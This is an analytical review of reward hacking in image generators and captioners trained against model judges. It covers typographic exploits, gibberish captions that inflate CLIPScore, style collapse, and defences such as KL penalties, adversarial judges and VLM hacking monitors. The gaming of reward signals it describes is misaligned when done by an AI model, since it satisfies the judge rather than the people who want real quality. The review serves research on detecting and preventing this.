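In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores differed between prompts. They argue that training toward one global target for all prompts therefore causes reward hacking. The loss they criticize is a constant target minus the reward, and the constant disappears from the gradient, so the target can't be the cause by itself. Their argument is still useful because training keeps pushing for a higher score on a prompt even after the generator draws it as well as the judge can recognize. After that point, the score can rise only through the judge's errors.

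*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a hypothesis for why such errors exist. A judge reduces many human criteria to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Strong optimization then moves the policy toward outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where its scores are least reliable. The traits that still correlate with a high score, such as length or high contrast, are often easier to produce than real quality. The hypothesis is more useful for sorting known cases than for predicting which trait a policy will exploit.

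### Captioners trained on CLIP similarity

In an early captioning case, *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) first trained a captioner to imitate human captions, then trained it for 25 more epochs with CLIPScore as the reward. Each step compared the score of a caption found by a wider search with that of the caption the model wrote by always taking the most likely next word. If the first caption scored higher, training made it more likely.

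They also tried CIDEr, an older reward that measures word overlap with human captions. The last column of the table shows how often a retrieval model, given only the caption, ranked the right image first.

| Training | CLIPScore | CIDEr | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.758 | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr reward | 0.759 | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore reward | 0.860 | 11.2 | 42.5% |
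| CLIPScore and grammar reward | 0.793 | 71.0 | 35.8% |

Training a captioner with CLIPScore as the reward raised its CLIPScore but nearly eliminated its overlap with human captions. Part of that drop is harmless, since the new captions mentioned details that the human ones left out. But the captions also became ungrammatical. One caption of an airport started sensibly and ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Another ended in "motion stance p".

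CLIP's text encoder learned to match captions to images, which it could do without learning grammar. A repeated or stray word therefore raises the reward if it moves the caption's vector closer to the image's, even if the sentence makes no sense.

The retrieval test largely measures the reward a second time, because the retrieval model was also a CLIP model. The captioner's advantage over human captions, which led to the right image only 29.5% of the time, is therefore weak evidence of better captions. Better evidence that the captions gained some real content comes from a separate test set, for which people had written notes on the background of each image. The captioner trained on CLIPScore recovered 20.8% of the words in these notes, compared with 13.1% for the one trained on CIDEr. But this measure doesn't penalize extra words, so a caption can ramble without lowering its score.

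To repair the grammar, the researchers trained a small network to tell human captions from copies with repeated, missing or shuffled words, and added its output to the reward. Most of the repetition disappeared. In comparisons with captions from the CIDEr-trained model, people preferred the new captions 51% of the time and the CIDEr captions 31% of the time. CLIPScore fell to 0.793, losing about two-thirds of its gain over imitation. That fraction is only a rough estimate of how much of the gain depended on broken language, because optimizing a second reward can also lower the score on the first.

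### Longer answers and unchecked details

A language-model judge usually notices broken grammar. It is more likely to miss plausible but false details, because many judges reward informative answers without checking them against the image.

A simple model shows when invented detail pays. Suppose a true detail earns 1 point. A false one also earns 1 point if the judge misses it and costs 1 point if the judge catches it. If a detail is true with probability $p$ and the judge catches a share $d$ of false details, adding the detail earns on average

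$$p + (1-p)(1-d) - (1-p)d = 1 - 2(1-p)d$$

If the judge catches fewer than half of the false details, the captioner gains on average even by adding details that are certainly false, and its captions will get longer for as long as the judge keeps rewarding them. If the judge catches 80%, only details with at least a 37.5% chance of being true are worth adding.

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) describes an early attempt to deal with reward hacking in VLMs. The model, LLaVA-RLHF, learned from a reward model trained on comparisons in which annotators identified the answer with more invented details. The researchers also gave the reward model image captions and the correct options for multiple-choice questions. In the terms above, this should raise $d$, though only for details that the captions cover. They report that the added facts reduced reward hacking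 and that LLaVA-RLHF beat other models by 60% on MMHal-Bench. The 60% figure is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the added facts contributed.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues still listed verbosity as a typical form of reward hacking. The MM-RLHF results from 2025 may be a mild multimodal case, since one trained model scored higher on MMHal-Bench but invented details in the same share of its answers as before.

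### Writing the number instead of drawing it

Image generators can exploit how a judge reads text in an image, as well as how it recognizes what the image shows. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO, a method that treats each noise-removal step as an action and makes steps that lead to high scores more likely. For one reward, the VLM LLaVA described the generated image, and BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description recovered.

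The researchers used this reward with prompts that asked for a certain number of animals. The generator drew lettering that resembled the requested number instead of learning to count. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA presumably read the lettering and put the number in its description. BERTScore compares two texts, so it could not detect the extra turtles.

Black and colleagues call this a typographic attack, a term they take from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and others, 2021). It probably works because of how CLIP, LLaVA's image encoder, was trained. Captions of web images often repeat words that appear in the image, such as those on a poster or shop sign. An encoder matches more of these images to their captions if it gives the written word "turtle" a vector close to that of an actual turtle. CLIP's vectors also hold little information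 about how many objects an image contains, so a written "six" may be the clearest evidence of six objects that the judge receives.

A developer can't fix this by making the judge ignore writing, because many prompts ask for signs or labels. GPT-4.1 was harder to fool this way in Hwang and colleagues' tests, and other newer judges may be too.

Black and colleagues also saw a change that is less clearly exploitation. When they trained the generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", the images matched the prompts much better, but nearly all of them became more like cartoons or artwork, although the reward did not explicitly include style. The researchers suggest that such scenes are more often cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily, which would be a weakness in the judge.

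In another run, the researchers trained on ImageReward and checked the images with a separate aesthetic scorer. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic scores began to drop within 25,000 scored images, although they considered the problem mild.

### Images that converge on one picture

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues trained the same generator using the judge's gradients. Their method, DRaFT, passes the gradient back through the noise-removal steps to a small set of added weights. Training raised the average HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.303 when the gradient passed through all 50 steps, and to 0.347 when it passed through only the last one.

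The generator was trained on an aesthetic score with 45 prompts, each naming an animal. Its images improved at first, then collapsed to very similar ones. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units didn't prevent the collapse. Adding a bonus for differences between images increased variety, but it lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

Clark and colleagues attribute the collapse to deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes this, arguing that collapse follows from maximizing the expected reward, however good the reward is. Suppose a generator can draw two excellent images of a wolf, and a perfect judge gives them 8.0 and 7.9. If the generator draws the first with probability $p$, its average score is

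$$8.0p + 7.9(1-p) = 7.9 + 0.1p$$

The average is highest when $p$ is 1, so the generator should never draw the second image. Switching off parts of the scorer can't help, because training then maximizes the new reward in the same way.

The argument is convincing for a judge that scores one image at a time, since it can't detect that all the other images look the same. But Clark and colleagues also have a point, because developers want variety and the reward left it out. A more accurate judge of single images therefore won't prevent this kind of collapse.

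Some of the damage from DRaFT did come from the judges. When CLIP similarity was the reward, the score for "a raccoon washing dishes" kept rising, but the image quality eventually got worse. After training on preference scorers, the generator sometimes drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Much of the gain was also specific to the scorer used in training. A generator trained on HPSv2 raised its HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.354, while one trained on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of that gain. Both scorers started from the same kind of CLIP model and learned from people's choices between images. Some of the difference may reflect differences in taste between the people who made those choices, rather than error.

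### Four rewards on Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of rewards, using reinforcement learning to train Janus-Pro, a unified multimodal model. They tried four reward settings: the preference scorer HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the prompt-matching judge ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. They trained for three passes through the prompts, or about 3,000 steps, and tracked eight scores throughout, including DeQA, which measures image quality.

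| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, Aesthetic Score | Grounding DINO, ORM | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated color |
| Grounding DINO | Its own | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| ORM | Its own | HPS, Aesthetic Score, DeQA | Simple scenes centered on the objects |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Steadier, moderate gains | No clear pattern reported | Color still oversaturated |

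These results are for the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, and the 7-billion-parameter version showed similar trends. The researchers plot the HPS run only to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterward.

The other three scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, did not rise consistently under any reward. PickScore predicts people's choices, as HPS does, and VQAScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, as ORM does. The gains therefore did not carry over even to judges with nearly the same purpose.

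The oversaturated color probably comes from HPS itself. Clark and colleagues had already noticed that HPSv2 made images more colorful and less photorealistic with a different generator and training method. The simple scenes also make sense, because a busy background adds nothing to an object detector's score and may hide the objects it is meant to detect.

Structural defects appeared under every reward. They included duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body merged with a bear's head. A judge can encourage defects by scoring them too highly or allow them by failing to detect them. Grounding DINO and ORM seem more likely to have failed to detect them, since they gave both images the same score in most of Hong and colleagues' pairs of clean and defective images.

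Hong and colleagues describe these defects as a loophole that the generator exploits, but their evidence for that is weaker. They report that a score for freedom from artifacts didn't meaningfully rise in any run, which shows that training failed to remove the defects but not that it created them. The examples are also selected images, so they don't show how often each defect occurred.

Results on WISE, a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, help separate real improvement from exploitation. Consistency measures whether the image shows what the prompt implies.

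| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward improved the small model on both measures, so these runs were not purely reward hacking. HPS made the large model's images less realistic and less consistent with the prompts, while raising their aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653. Grounding DINO also lowered the large model's realism. Perhaps the large model had less real quality left to gain, so more of the remaining reward came from the judge's errors. This is a tentative reading of a few runs, and GPT-4o is an old grader that often misses visual defects.

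### Weak and strong judges

Ba and colleagues suggest that judges with low agreement with people are easier to exploit. On two datasets of people's choices between images, CLIP was right 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, and two newer scorers called ICT and HP 87.6% and 88.5%. The researchers then trained a generator on CLIP alone and recorded how all four scores changed from their starting values:

| Score | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
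|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Between steps 300 and 400, the generator's CLIP reward rose by less than one percentage point, while its HP preference score fell by more than three.

Ba and colleagues report that their experiments confirm the hypothesis about weak judges. The hypothesis is plausible, but accuracy alone doesn't explain this table. ICT and HP agree with people about equally often, yet ICT's score rose and HP's fell on the same images. ICT measures how well an image matches its text, as CLIP does, so it probably misses some of the same flaws. Ba and others also developed ICT and one of the two datasets in earlier work, which may inflate ICT's measured accuracy.

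### Reward gradients and sampled scores

DDPO and the Janus-Pro runs used only the scores of sampled images, while DRaFT used gradients. Training on scores alone can strengthen only what the generator already draws occasionally. Black and colleagues note that the original model never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", and that training on this prompt alone would probably never have improved it. The same limit applies to exploits. In 50,000 samples, a trick that appears in one image in 10,000 will turn up about five times, but a one-in-a-million trick will probably not turn up at all.

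A judge's gradient can lead the generator to a trick that none of its earlier images used. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by training a generator to draw images for prompts such as "mouse" that an image classifier would label as a cat. The animals mostly kept their shapes but took on catlike textures, because the classifier relied heavily on texture and the gradient pushed the generator to exploit this.

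Gradient methods are also much faster. On the aesthetic score, DRaFT was more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) finds that gradient methods reach high rewards sooner, but warns that optimizing an imperfect reward model directly is risky.

This doesn't prove the hypothesis, which Hong and colleagues cite from earlier work, that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking. A faster method reaches the judge's errors sooner, but at the same score it may have done no more damage. Training on sampled scores alone also produced the lettering above the turtles. DRaFT couldn't have found that trick through the same reward, because gradients can't pass from the score back to the pixels through LLaVA's written description. Both kinds of training produced oversaturated color when HPS was the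 reward.

A fair test would train the same generator with DRaFT and with DDPO, stop each run at the same judge score, and have people compare the images. Until someone does that, speed is the safest difference to plan for. If DRaFT's advantage held for the number of scored images, it would need fewer than 250 to make the progress that takes DDPO 50,000. A developer who checked the output only once every few thousand images could then miss the entire period in which the images were improving.

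## Defences against exploitation of the judge

One defence is to stop training before the images get worse. This takes no extra computation, but the developer has to notice the right moment and gives up any real improvement that further training would have brought. The other methods try to make longer training safe.

### The KL penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without a KL penalty on three rewards: GenEval's object detectors, a program that checks lettering, and PickScore. Their method draws each noise-removal step from a normal distribution, so the penalty at a given step is proportional to the squared difference between the trained model's prediction and the original model's. DeQA and ImageReward, which played no part in training, graded images for a separate set of prompts:

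| Reward | KL penalty | Score on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | GenEval 0.63, lettering 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

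With the penalty, the generator reached the same GenEval score and kept almost all of its image quality. In the PickScore runs without the penalty, the images converged on one style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The PickScore runs still look equally good in the table because DeQA and ImageReward grade one image at a time and can't detect similarity between images.

The penalty made training take longer, and some prompts still produced reward hacking. Liu and colleagues argue from their training curves that the penalty does more than early stopping, because the penalized run eventually reaches the same reward as the unpenalized one, with better images. Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) disagree in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, where they found that the penalty mainly slows training and that runs with and without it show similar damage at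 similar rewards.

Liang and colleagues describe this result without measuring it, and they use a different training method, so Flow-GRPO's numbers are stronger evidence. But final scores can't answer the question, because a run without the penalty might still produce decent images when it reaches 0.95 and worse ones only later. Answering it would require comparing checkpoints from both runs at the same reward.

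The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, may explain part of the disagreement. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the judge scores one image $\Delta$ points higher than another, the ideal penalized generator multiplies the ratio of their original probabilities by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the effect of a misleading score.

Suppose the original model draws a flawed image 100 times less often than a good one, but the judge scores the flawed image 0.1 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model still draws the flawed image 37 times less often than the good one. With $\beta$ at 0.01, it draws the flawed image 220 times more often.

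A penalty that is too strong keeps the score from rising much. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), training on PickScore raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82 without the penalty, but only to 21.84 with it.

He et al. try to avoid this drawback by penalizing only the images whose rewards look suspicious. For each image, they calculate the share of the batch it beats on the trained reward, then subtract the average share it beats on two other scorers, Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two gets a suspicion score of 0.65. They report that penalizing about the most suspicious 10% is enough to prevent hacking, with negligible overhead.

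They also periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the generator, so that the penalty doesn't hold back later progress. But if the copy has already learned a bad behaviour, the penalty discourages the generator from unlearning it. The gate also fails when the other two scorers reward the same flaw. In Hong's test of clean and defective images, Aesthetic Score rated the defective image higher more often than not.

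*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive KL penalty reduced blank white backgrounds, one symptom of reward hacking, while keeping rewards high.

### Combining judges

A second judge can penalize flaws that the first doesn't measure. When Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval alone, it drew the right objects but often left out the background. Adding HPS as a second reward restored richer scenes and delayed the shortcuts, but didn't eliminate them, and the researchers still recommend early stopping.

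Combining rewards also slows progress on each one. After 300 iterations with GenEval as the only reward, their version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on GenEval. With GenEval, CLIP and HPS weighted equally, its GenEval score was 0.924. The GRPO baseline's score fell further, from 0.962 to 0.771.

The weights are hard to set when combining rewards. Mao and colleagues trained a generator on PickScore and lettering accuracy together. Lettering accuracy reached 0.91, as high as when they trained on it alone, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the original model's score.

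Ba and colleagues tried four sets of weights for combining the scores of CLIP, ICT, HPS and HP into one reward. The best set improved all four scores on 13.4% of test samples, compared with 13.7% for training on HP alone. Adding the weaker judges to HP therefore did not help on this measure.

How much averaging helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. If $K$ judges have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the error of their average has standard deviation

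$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}}$$

Averaging the scores of four equally noisy judges halves the standard deviation of the error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8. Hong and colleagues saw the effect of shared errors when they combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Neither judge reliably penalized warped objects or extra limbs, so the generator kept producing them.

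### Adding a reward for images without artifacts

Hong and colleagues therefore built a judge for the blind spot itself. ArtifactReward needs only about 200 generated images that people have labeled as clean or defective. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B and improves the instruction instead of the model's weights:

1. The VLM answers a simple question about artifacts for each labeled image.
2. An automatic procedure collects its mistakes, reflects on samples of them, and writes revised instructions.
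3. The instructions that give the highest probability to the correct labels go on to the next round.

One resulting instruction tells the VLM to look for irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and to disregard deliberate artistic styles. The probability that the image has no artifacts then becomes an extra reward. GPT-4o graded the trained Janus-Pro models on WISE:

| Model | Reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Consistency with prompt |
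|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2420 |
| 1B | HPS | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.2960 |
| 1B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.5760 | 0.5470 | 0.3000 |
| 7B | None | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4340 |
| 7B | HPS | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.4160 |
| 7B | HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.6605 | 0.5815 | 0.4255 |

For the 1B model, ArtifactReward more than doubled the gain in realism but reduced the gain in aesthetics by about 28%. Hong and colleagues consider this trade-off expected, since the aesthetic grade had partly rewarded exaggerated color. That fits the other 1B runs, where aesthetics fell only when HPS was one of the rewards. For the 7B model, ArtifactReward reversed the loss of realism caused by HPS, but consistency stayed below its starting level.

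The main weakness of this evidence is that models graded all the results. On a second benchmark with different model graders, adding ArtifactReward to HPS and Grounding DINO slightly lowered the 7B model's perceptual score, from 0.4615 to 0.4558.

ArtifactReward also preferred the defective image in 39 of the 202 test pairs. The paper doesn't report whether the test pairs overlap with the images used to improve the instruction, so the judge's accuracy on new images could be lower. Because the judge stays fixed during training, the generator can learn to exploit its remaining errors, perhaps by drawing plain scenes with few details that could go wrong.

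### Retraining the judge during the run

Mao and colleagues let the judge change along with the generator. Their method, Adv-GRPO, starts from PickScore and uses reference images by a stronger generator, Qwen-Image. Whenever the new images score higher on average than the references, training updates the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references up and the new images down:

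$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}\left[\log R(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\left[\log(1 - R(x))\right]$$

A trick that raises the reward therefore soon becomes evidence that an image is generated, and stops paying.

Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, compared with 22.82 for Flow-GRPO, and experts preferred its image quality to Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons. The Flow-GRPO baseline seems to have had no KL penalty, so these results don't show that Adv-GRPO beats a well-tuned version of Flow-GRPO. The margin of error on the 70% figure is unclear, because the paper gives the size of the human study as 12,000 judgments in one place and 300 in another.

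In the lettering experiment, experts preferred Adv-GRPO's aesthetics 85.3% of the time. This result supports combining rewards rather than retraining a judge, because a program that checks letters can't learn from reference images, so the researchers instead added a reward for similarity to a reference image.

Some of the original biases remained. Compared with the untrained generator, training on PickScore somewhat reduced image quality, and training on lettering somewhat reduced aesthetics. Mao and colleagues then replaced PickScore with a small classifier on top of the frozen image encoder DINOv2. Experts preferred the aesthetics of the resulting images to those from the untrained generator 72.4% of the time, and image quality and prompt match also improved.

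However, the GenEval score rose only from 0.61 to 0.69, far less than when Liu and colleagues trained directly on that benchmark. The classifier learns whatever separates the references from the generated images, whether that is quality or style. Mao and colleagues use this deliberately to teach the generator an anime style, but a developer who wants only better images may also get Qwen-Image's style.

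### A separate target for each prompt

Ba and colleagues attribute hacking to using a single target for all prompts, but the underlying problem is that training never stops pushing for a higher score. The best acceptable picture of a plain white mug might score 0.24 on HPS, while fireworks over a harbor might score 0.32. If training keeps pushing the mug picture's score toward 0.32, the generator can reach it only by producing images the judge overrates.

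Their method, Pareto-guided optimal transport, gives each prompt its own stopping point. Before training, the generator draws 50 images per prompt and four judges score them. The method keeps the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image matches on every score while beating them on at least one. During training, it pairs new images that fall short with frontier images so that the total squared distance between their scores is small, and trains the generator to close the gap. For a single judge, the usual loss is a constant $C$ minus the reward $r$, while the new loss is the squared distance to a target $r^*$. Their slopes are:

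$$\frac{d}{dr}(C - r) = -1, \qquad \frac{d}{dr}(r^* - r)^2 = -2(r^* - r)$$

The first slope never changes, while the second shrinks to zero as the score reaches the target.

Every 100 steps, a VLM also checks for signs of hacking. If it finds any, it removes the judge it identifies as the cause and rolls training back to an earlier checkpoint. Once only reliable judges remain, the method replaces the fixed frontier with the best images from the current batch. The ceiling can then rise again, so the second stage depends on those judges being hard to exploit.

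Generating the images for the frontier takes two hours, about 12% of the training time, and each training step takes 3% longer. Ten annotators preferred the results to the original model's 76.3% of the time, to those from a weighted combination of all four judges 79.6% of the time, and to those from HP alone 61.3% of the time.

With only the fixed frontier, the separate targets improved all four scores in 7.4% of samples, fewer than ordinary weighted sums did. Adding the VLM check raised this to 14.9%, and the second stage raised it to 17.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from removing bad judges partway through.

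### Catching exploitation early

That VLM check has the best evidence of early detection. GPT-4o receives the current images, an image from the original model, and examples of how training on each judge goes wrong, such as vertical stripes for HPS and pixelated textures for CLIP. On 200 samples, GPT-4o agreed with experts 90.5% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 87.5%. In training, the check flagged HPS at step 200, the same step at which experts dated the start of the damage.

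This is one run, and the check relies on examples of known failures. If each check also had an independent 9.5% chance of raising a false alarm, a healthy run with eight checks would have a 55% chance of at least one.

**A held-out judge** is one that training never optimizes, preferably from a different model family so that it doesn't share the first judge's errors. DeQA served this purpose in Flow-GRPO. Its scores clearly reflected the damage from training on GenEval, but not the loss of variety from training on PickScore. None of these studies measured whether a held-out judge detects problems before people can see them. The judge is also no longer fully independent once a developer uses its scores to choose checkpoints or settings.

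**Diverging scores** are easy to monitor, but the evidence that they help is mixed. Ba and colleagues tracked the four judges on 50 images per checkpoint for one prompt and concluded that average scores gave no warning. However, ICT rose by 6% and CLIP fell by 7% between steps 100 and 200, so the scores did diverge as the damage began. HPS, the judge that caused the damage, fell by 1%, so a developer watching for a sharp rise in its score would have missed the problem. KL divergence jumped for all four judges at step 200, so it didn't identify HPS as the cause either, and it had dropped back by step 300.

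Mao and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when generated images score higher than the references. In their own runs, the generated images scored higher throughout training, so this sign can't show when reward hacking starts.

**Periodic human comparison** measures what the developer cares about, but there is no direct evidence on how early it detects exploitation. Mao's and Ba's preference studies compared finished models. Small checks will often miss gradual damage. With 100 comparisons against the original model, the standard error is about 5 points. If the true win rate had fallen from 50% to 40%, an alarm set two standard errors below 50% would go off only about half the time. Annotators should also see several images per prompt, since a generator that draws the same attractive picture every time can win every one-to-one comparison.

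## Whether a weaker judge can train a stronger generator

A judge can be weaker than the generator it trains by having fewer parameters, by often picking the worse of two images, or by being unable to generate such images itself. It can be weak in one of these ways without being weak in the others. Qwen3-VL-30B is a large VLM that can't generate images, yet Huang and colleagues used it to train the image generator Qwen-Image and raised its score on GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval, from 32.4 to 60.1. So a judge doesn't need to be able to generate images. It is harder to say how accurate it has to be and whether its size matters.

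### What an inaccurate judge adds

Suppose two images have true qualities $q_1$ and $q_2$, with $q_1$ the higher, and the judge picks the better one with probability $p$. Compared with a random pick, the judge's pick improves quality on average by

$$p q_1 + (1-p) q_2 - \frac{q_1 + q_2}{2} = (p - 0.5)(q_1 - q_2)$$

On average, a judge that is right 65% of the time beats a random pick by 0.15 of the quality gap between the two images. If the images have qualities of 8 and 6, a random pick averages 7 and the judge's pick averages 7.3. A judge that is right 40% of the time does worse than random by 0.10 of the gap, so its picks average 6.8. The generator's ability doesn't appear in the formula, so a weak judge can improve a strong generator as long as the judge is right more than half the time on that generator's images. GPT-4o, at about 60% on images from recent generators, would beat a random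 pick by about 0.10 of the gap.

Benchmark accuracy can be misleading because it counts every pair equally, however much the two outputs differ in quality. Suppose the quality gap is 4 points in half the pairs and 0.4 in the other half. Compared with choosing at random, a judge that is right on 80% of the large gaps and 50% of the small ones gains 0.6 points per pair. A judge that is right on 40% of the large gaps and 90% of the small ones loses 0.12 points per pair, although both judges are 65% accurate. A model that judges lighting well but never notices extra limbs could behave like the second judge.

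### Random errors, shared errors and harder pairs

A weaker judge may be able to train a stronger generator because checking an output can be easier than producing it. Counting the turtles in a picture, for example, takes less skill than drawing exactly six. The judge's random errors also mostly cancel out over many judgments.

A judge's consistent errors don't cancel out over a long training run. Suppose a generator makes 100 kinds of mistake, all equally bad and equally common. One judge is right 65% of the time about each kind, while another is always right about 65 kinds and always wrong about the other 35. The two are equally useful for a single choice, but over a long run the first pushes the generator away from all 100 mistakes, while the second pushes it toward 35 of them. Adding more judges won't help if they make the same errors. Checking an image isn't always easy either, and GPT-4o's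 results on human anatomy were near chance. Finding a mistake also doesn't supply a correct image, which is one reason BAGEL gained so little from choosing between its own charts.

Pairs also get harder to judge as the generator improves. Early in training, a judge might be right 65% of the time about images 2 points apart, so picking the image it prefers gains an average of 0.3 points over picking at random. If its accuracy later falls to 55% and the gap to 0.5 points, the gain is 0.025 points, a twelfth as much. GRPO divides the scores by their standard deviation, so its updates don't shrink along with the gain.

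### Judges from 1 to 26 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues trained judges of five sizes on image preferences, then used each judge's gradients to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. People checked how well the generators' images matched 240 prompts. The two accuracy columns show how often each judge chose the preferred image, first on unseen pairs from its own training source and then on pairs from other datasets.

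| Judge | Accuracy, same source (%) | Accuracy, other datasets (%) | FLUX.1-dev score | Seedream 3.0 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1B | 64.7 | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4 | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4 | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger judges generally trained better generators, but a judge's accuracy on the familiar pairs did not reliably predict how well it trained a generator. The 4B judge was less accurate than the 2B judge on those pairs but trained a much better Seedream. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on other datasets predicts the results better. Most of the table fits that claim, although the 4B and 8B judges were equally accurate on the other datasets and their Seedream results differed by two points.

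Judge size made more difference for Seedream than for FLUX. On pairs from its own source, the 26B judge beat guessing by about twice as much as the 1B judge did (28.4 points to 14.7). FLUX's gains were in roughly the same ratio, 6.6 points to 3.7. Seedream gained 10.7 points from the 26B judge but only 0.8 from the 1B judge, and with 240 prompts a gain of 0.8 could easily be noise. Seedream was already the better generator, so this looks like the problem of harder pairs. The pattern also appeared when the judges only selected among Seedream's partly generated images, without any training. The 1B judge added 1.0 point and the 26B judge added 6.4. The 1B judge's trouble with Seedream therefore can't come only from the generator learning to exploit the judge.

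Replacing the 8B judge with the 26B judge raised the full Seedream model's score by 3.2 points, but raised the score of a smaller version, with about a fifth of the parameters, by only 1.8. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger generators need larger judges. Two versions of one generator are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result is consistent with the FLUX comparison.

Even a small judge still improved a strong generator. After the video generator Seedance 1.0 was trained with the 1B judge, people preferred its new text-to-video results to its old ones by a net 28% of comparisons. With the 26B judge, the margin was 49%. The test set has 300 prompts, so even the smaller margin is well beyond sampling error.

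Better training data provided some of the same benefit as a larger judge. When Wu and colleagues trained the 8B judge on written reasons from a stronger model, the Seedream score rose from 81.6 to 83.6, more than half the gain from using the 26B judge instead of the 8B one.

The paper's claim that large judges resist reward hacking has less support. The claim rests on the spread of the judges' scores, which stayed wide late in training for the 26B judge and narrowed for the small ones. But scores can also narrow because a small judge becomes almost certain that the answer is "yes" for every image, and a wide spread of scores doesn't guarantee varied images.

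### Judges of similar size

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a training method called CompGen in *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation*. It generates prompts of controlled difficulty and breaks each into yes-or-no questions about objects, counts, attributes and relations. The reward is the average probability the judge assigns to "yes". The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (0.9 billion parameters) with several judges and averaged its scores across five benchmarks.

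| Judge | Questions per image | GenEval (%) | T2I-CompBench (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.08 | 29.94 | 54.90 |
| InstructBLIP | Several | 42.04 | 39.21 | 57.22 |
| CLIP-FlanT5-XXL | Several | 45.11 | 31.60 | 60.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Several | 49.23 | 37.43 | 64.40 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | Several | 53.88 | 37.68 | 66.62 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | One | 44.02 | 36.36 | 61.44 |

The average rises from 57.22% with the weakest judge to 66.62% with the strongest. The two LLaVA judges both have 13 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them. With LLaVA-1.6 as the judge, asking one question instead of several lowered the average by more than five points, over twice the gap between the two LLaVA versions.

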